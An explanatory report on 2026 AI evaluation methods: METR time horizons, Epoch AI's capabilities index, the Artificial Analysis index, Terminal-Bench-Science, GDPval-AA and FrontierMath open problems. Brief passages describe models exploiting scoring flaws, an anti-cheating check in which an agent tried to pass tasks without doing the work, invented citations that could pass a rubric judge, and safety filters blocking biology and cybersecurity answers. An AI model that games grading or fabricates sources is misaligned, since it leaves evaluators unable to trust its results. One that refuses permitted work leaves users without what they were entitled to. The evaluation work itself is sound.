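Evaluators can place a model accurately on METR's scale only if the test suite includes many tasks that the model sometimes fails. By January 2026, the suite had too few such tasks for the best models. Of its 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. The upper end, 66 hours, is more than 12 times the lower end, or about 3.6 doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, that equals almost 16 months of progress. In May, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

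Changing the tasks also changes the results. METR's January revision enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding, removing or altering many, some because models could exploit a flaw in the scoring. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, although the models were the same. This shortened the horizon's doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

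METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks to its test suite. Adding such tasks is expensive because people need days or weeks to complete each one, and METR needs several attempts to get a reliable time.

### Errors in the human times

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how errors in the human times would affect the horizons. METR averages only successful attempts, leaving out people who gave up or failed. Including the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

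The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, and the trend line moves up without becoming steeper. Only an error that differs between short and long tasks would change the slope. For example, METR might have given its hardest tasks to its best people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the others, and the horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

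Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether the time a task takes humans is an even measure of its difficulty for AI. He used the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks to estimate how hard tasks of each length were for them. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

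GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour nine months later. Much of that rise was in the range where longer tasks were barely harder for models, so part of the apparent speed-up may come from the unit of measurement.

### Where the two scales agree

| | Epoch Capabilities Index | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| What determines difficulty | Which models do well on a test | How long people take |
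| Material | 41 benchmarks | Mostly software, machine-learning and security tasks |
| Earliest model | GPT-3.5 (2022), in the April 2026 study | GPT-2 (2019) |
| Speed-up estimated by Epoch AI | 90%, in April 2024 | 40%, in October 2024 |

One scale seems to show linear growth and the other exponential growth, but this is only a difference in units. If A = e^C and B = e^D, Epoch AI's formula becomes

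expected score = A^α / (A^α + B^α)

This predicts the same scores, but A rises exponentially when C rises linearly. METR's horizon corresponds to A, and its logarithm to C. Test scores alone cannot determine whether capability "really" grows linearly or exponentially. They can show whether C is rising faster than before, and both scales indicate that it has been since 2024.

The index does not use human times, so the uneven stretch that Fithian found cannot have caused the speed-up it shows. That makes it more likely that models did begin to improve faster in 2024, but the two scales give different dates and sizes for the speed-up.

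Epoch AI's index assumes that one number can represent a model's ability. If one model is better at mathematics and another at reading images, one number for each model can't reproduce both results, and their order depends on which tests Epoch AI includes. METR has less of this problem because it uses a narrower set of tasks, but it has to assume, which the index does not, that tasks which take people longer are harder for models in a regular way.

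Neither scale is good evidence about work outside programming and mathematics. Epoch AI points out that the three measures on which progress sped up are concentrated in those two fields, where software can check the answers. Zhang and colleagues found a similar division among open models released between mid-2022 and early 2025. For a given amount of training compute, the best score a model could reach kept rising in mathematics but stayed nearly constant on four other tests, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, where most of the progress came from using more compute.

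In follow-up work, METR found that horizons in other fields grow at similar rates but can be much longer or shorter, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

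## What do evaluators use once exam questions no longer separate models?

In May 2026 Epoch AI declared the recipe behind GPQA and most of the older tests obsolete. According to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), the recipe has four conditions:

- The questions contain only text.
- The tasks are short, taking an expert several hours at most.
- A grader can easily tell whether an answer is right.
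- Human experts do better than models.

Many science, mathematics and programming tests that meet all four conditions are now saturated. Epoch AI advises test designers to give up at least one condition, but warns that this takes more time and money.

### Giving up one condition at a time

Adding images is probably the easiest change. Epoch AI's staff ordered a piece of IKEA furniture, laid out and labelled the parts, and asked models to find the step in the manual that first uses each part. The best models scored around 40%. In a rough trial, people could do the task in well under half an hour, and it is as easy to mark as an exam. But tests with images can saturate quickly too. Epoch AI's article also mentioned ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as a test of this type. Four months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on one version, ARC-AGI-3.

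Evaluators use longer tasks to test whether a model can keep track of many things at once. In early tests, they filled the model's context window, the text it can take in at one time, with data and asked questions about the data. A program can generate much of this data, so such tests are cheap but artificial. On one of them, GraphWalks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80%, while earlier models had scored less than 40%. Epoch AI considers two other kinds of task more promising: large software projects and long series of card games such as Magic: The Gathering, in which people get better from one game to the next. Longer tasks cost more, and METR had to pay people for days or weeks of work to extend its time horizon measure.

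Evaluators can test work that has no single right answer, such as a report or a legal brief, if they give up easy grading. Epoch AI suggests using a profession's existing judges. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked models' proofs by the same criteria they used for contestants. Evaluators could also submit models' papers to conferences or their stories to writing contests. But judges are slow and often disagree, as the two NeurIPS committees did.

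Finally, evaluators can set tasks on which scores can exceed human results. AlgoTune measures how much a model can speed up numerical programs, and PostTrainBench measures how well it can train another model. Human results are still useful for comparison, but Epoch AI sees no reason for PostTrainBench scores to stop at the human result of 51.1%. These scores are harder to interpret than exam marks, because doubling a program's speed may be trivial or impossible, depending on the program.

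### Nine tests in one index

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an Intelligence Index, which moved away from exam questions during 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 on 27 October, with these nine tests:

| Test | What the model does | Weight (%) | Tools | Best score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Writes memos, spreadsheets and slides for long business projects | 15 | Yes | 1812 (a rating) |
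| AutomationBench-AA | Carries out office routines in simulated business software | 5 | Yes | 78% |
| GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5 | No | 33% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes real software well enough for its maintainers to accept | 15 | Yes | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes technical jobs at a command line | 10 | Yes | 67% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out scientific analyses at a command line | 15 | Yes | 63% |
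| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 10 | Yes | 72% |
| AA-Omniscience | Recalls facts, and loses points for wrong guesses | 15 | No | 48 (a net score) |
| HLE-Diamond | Answers expert exam questions | 10 | No | 68% |

The six tests that give models tools carry 70% of the weight. Tests with private questions or answers carry 60%, up from 20% in the summer.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company removed MMLU-Pro from its index in January 2026, GPQA Diamond in September and the original Humanity's Last Exam in October. All three older exams are now on its legacy list.

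Changing the tests can separate models that previously scored the same. On 3 September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol the same index score, 61. The next day Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond from the index, added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf with a combined weight of 25%, and reported a 4-point lead for Astra, although neither model had changed.

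Version 5 also widened the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from 3 points to 12. This counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet released its parameters. The private questions are unlikely to be the main reason for the wider gap, because it was widest on two public tests, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science. They may still have contributed by exposing models that developers had trained for the public tests.

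GPT-6 Astra's index score fell from 61 to 57 between early September and late October because the tests were harder, so Artificial Analysis has started a separate Progress Index to track capability over time.

A low score on one of the new tests can also overstate how much models have left to learn. GDP.pdf gives credit for a task only if the model meets all of the task's criteria, which number about 13 on average. A model that met 92% of the criteria, with failures scattered at random, would score about 34%.

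Exam questions still make up part of the index. Epoch AI gives a good reason to keep some, which is that an agent's failure at a long task does not, alone, show whether it reasoned badly or lacked a fact. HLE-Diamond tests reasoning and knowledge in separate halves. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on reasoning, but 58% and 50% respectively on knowledge.

### Seventy research workflows

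Terminal-Bench-Science comes closer to a scientist's daily work than GPQA does. Researchers led by a Stanford University group released it in August 2026 with 70 tasks from the life, physical, earth, mathematical and engineering sciences. According to Terminal-Bench, practising scientists contributed the tasks from their own research.

Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* describes some of these tasks. In one, the agent receives a series of satellite images of 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet and has to work out how each lake drained, following a protocol written by experts. In another, it has to find a crack in a real object by comparing measurements with a computer simulation. In a third, it has to prove an inequality in Lean, a language for proofs that software can check.

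The agent works at a command line, where it can write and run programs, and each task has its own set of tests for the result. For the lakes, the tests might check that the agent classified all 40 and that enough of its labels match the experts'. The agent gets credit only if the result passes every test. Grading takes place in a separate software environment so that the agent cannot tamper with it. Before accepting a task, the organisers also had an agent try to cheat on it, to make sure that an agent could not pass without doing the work.

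The organisers received 920 proposals, approved 464 and ended up with 70 finished tasks. They had trouble finding tasks that were scientifically interesting, hard for agents and precise enough to grade. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, sees this as a general problem. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026), he argues that developers understand how to raise scores much better than evaluators understand how to create meaningful tests for the best models.

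| Model | Released in 2026 | Score (%) | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 10.5 | $5,840 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 21.4 | $14,180 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 22.4 | $4,220 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.0 | $6,990 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 40.0 | $6,250 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 68.1 | $4,997 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 63.3 | $4,874 |

The best score more than doubled, to 68%, within about a month of the test's release. Reviewers had rejected tasks that the best models of the time could solve easily, and Terminal-Bench names Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as the models used to set the difficulty. This filtering probably explains little of the increase. It could have made later models look better by comparison, but Claude Fable 5, which was not used to set the difficulty, scored no higher than those two models.

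With only 70 tasks, the test cannot separate the top two models. Snorkel AI gives GPT-6 Astra's standard error as 3.2 points, which is √(0.681 × 0.319 / 210). This formula treats three attempts at each task as 210 independent results, although a model that solves a task once will often solve it again. If all three attempts always had the same outcome, the divisor would be 70 and the standard error 5.6 points. Astra's 4.8-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is not significant with either standard error.

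Adding tasks would reduce the error, but each one is expensive to run. GPT-5.6 Sol's 210 attempts cost about $20 each. On GPQA Diamond, it wrote about 4,800 tokens per question, which cost around 10 cents at OpenAI's September price of $20 per million tokens. An attempt at a research task costs about 200 times as much as an exam question. Prices also vary between models. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives averages of $26.54 and 44 minutes per task across the whole index for the model that led in November with a score of 65.

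Terminal-Bench-Science aims for agents to take over technical work and leave people to choose the research questions and interpret the results. A high score is good evidence that an agent can carry out an analysis a scientist has specified, but weak evidence that it could choose the right analysis itself.

### Professional work without an answer key

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to measure how well models do the work of 44 occupations in nine major industries. For example, a model might have to use a hotel's booking records to forecast next year's income in a spreadsheet and write a one-page memo for the owner. Two good analysts would produce different files, so a grader cannot compare the result with an answer key.

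Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA. The model being tested can search the web, run code and open the files that come with the task, and it submits one or more files of its own. A language model drawn from a panel of three then chooses the better of two submissions for the same task, without being told which models produced them.

From many such choices, Artificial Analysis calculates an Elo rating, a measure first used for chess players. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that a judge prefers A's work to B's is

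P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis set human experts at 1000 and gave Claude Fable 5 a rating of 1818 and Claude Opus 4.8 a rating of 1638. By this formula, judges should prefer Fable 5's work to Opus 4.8's about 74% of the time, and to the experts' about 99% of the time.

Employers might not agree with these judges. A language model may favour the style in which other language models write, and a panel from several developers reduces only the preference for a judge's own relatives. Ratings also depend on what the evaluator assumes about the judges' mistakes. GDPval-AA now uses a method called Crowd-BT, which allows for them:

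share of votes for A = ηP + (1 − η)(1 − P)

Here η is the chance that a vote goes to the work that is really preferable. If A gets 89% of the votes and the judges never make mistakes, A's lead is about 360 points. If the judges are right only 90% of the time, P, the chance that A's work is really preferable, must be almost 0.99, and the lead is more than 700 points. When Artificial Analysis adopted the method, the ratings changed but the order of the models stayed largely the same, so the order is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps. The company has also replaced the human reference point with a model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, set at 1600.

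Rubrics, or lists of requirements, are another way to grade such work. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis combines them with judges' choices between two submissions. A judge decides whether a memo meets each requirement, such as stating the right total or naming a particular risk. This makes the grade easier to explain, but the judge sees only the submission, not the files it cites. It is told to accept any citation that is specific and well formed, so an invented source could pass unless another requirement exposes it. In Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test, graders check the work against the source documents and give no credit if they find a serious fabrication, according to Artificial Analysis.

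GDPval-AA had the largest weight in the index in June 2026, at 20%. Its weight had fallen to 10% by September, and Artificial Analysis dropped the test in October. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call GDPval "woefully inadequate" for today's models because OpenAI designed it before agents were in wide use. Their paper introduces a competing test, on which the best model scores 12%. Nearly every model scores zero on its finance and legal tasks, so those tasks separate models no better than a saturated exam does. Kan and colleagues also warn that some models lose points on biology and cybersecurity because safety filters stop them from answering.

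### Problems that nobody has solved

A test can have easy grading even if nobody knows the answers. In 1769 the mathematician Leonhard Euler conjectured that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fifth power. In 1966 two researchers found a counterexample by computer:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Finding these numbers took almost two centuries, but anyone with a calculator can check them in a minute.

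Epoch AI looked for unsolved problems with this property for FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it launched in July 2026 after a 14-problem pilot. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* gives the example of a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the group M₂₃. Mathematicians believe such a polynomial exists but have not found one. A program can quickly check a proposed answer, but searching through candidates is hopeless, so a solver probably needs a new idea. The contributors guessed the best-suited mathematician would need between one week and ten years of full-time work, depending on the problem.

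Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of unsolved mathematics problems, which an editorial board of three mathematicians sorts by importance from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". Epoch AI gives each new frontier model four attempts per problem, with web search and up to a million tokens per attempt. In the pilot, models could usually solve easier variants with known answers, but they made little progress on the real problems and sometimes gave up when they recognised one as unsolved.

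Leakage is a much smaller concern here than on an exam, because no training data can contain an answer that nobody has found. OpenAI has bought access to the checking programs and could use them to train a model, but if that model found the M₂₃ polynomial, it would still have made a discovery. The experts might have overlooked a published result that contains most of a solution, though Epoch AI considers this unlikely for the better-known problems.

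The benchmark cannot provide a stable score. Once someone solves a problem, later models can look up the solution, so Epoch AI removes the problem and does not publish percentage scores. Failures are also hard to interpret, because a problem may have no solution that Epoch AI's programs could confirm. Epoch AI guesses that this is true of between 10% and 40% of the problems. If Euler's conjecture had been true, for example, there would have been no counterexample for a program to check. The benchmark also favours number theory and combinatorics and excludes much of mathematics, such as building a new theory, because each solution must be an object that a program can check.

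Developers increasingly present problems their models have solved as evidence of ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions two open problems in black hole physics. Such examples show that a model can make discoveries, but not how often it fails. Epoch AI wants its list of problems, chosen in advance, to serve as a "denominator" against which people can count successes.

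In October 2026, OpenAI released results from a much larger set of problems. Mowshowitz (October 2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each. According to Retraction Watch (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9%, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found in November that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that software can check. Mathematicians would have to read the other 400 or so, which is far more work than running one of Epoch AI's checking programs. The 9% also combines full solutions with partial progress, and a different list of problems could give a very different figure.

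### Forecasting contests

In a forecasting contest, participants estimate the probability of future events, and the organisers score the estimates once the outcomes are known. A model cannot have memorised the answers, because the events have not yet happened when it makes its estimates.

The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (December 2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that on questions from May to August 2026 the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year before spring 2026, they had led by 20 points. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened:

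lead = 100 × ln(professionals' probability / AI systems' probability)

If the AI systems gave a 50% chance to an event that then happened, a lead of 20 points means the professionals gave it 61%, and a lead of 0.26 points means they gave it 50.1%. In September 2026, AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AFP (October 2026) reports that no AI had won it before.

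These results are strong evidence that AI systems can now forecast about as well as professionals on the kinds of question Metaculus asks. They are less useful for measuring progress over several years. Each season's questions may be easier or harder than the last season's, so comparing AI systems across seasons depends on the professionals' skill staying the same. Evaluators also have to wait for the events to happen. The results for the summer questions came out in December, three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.
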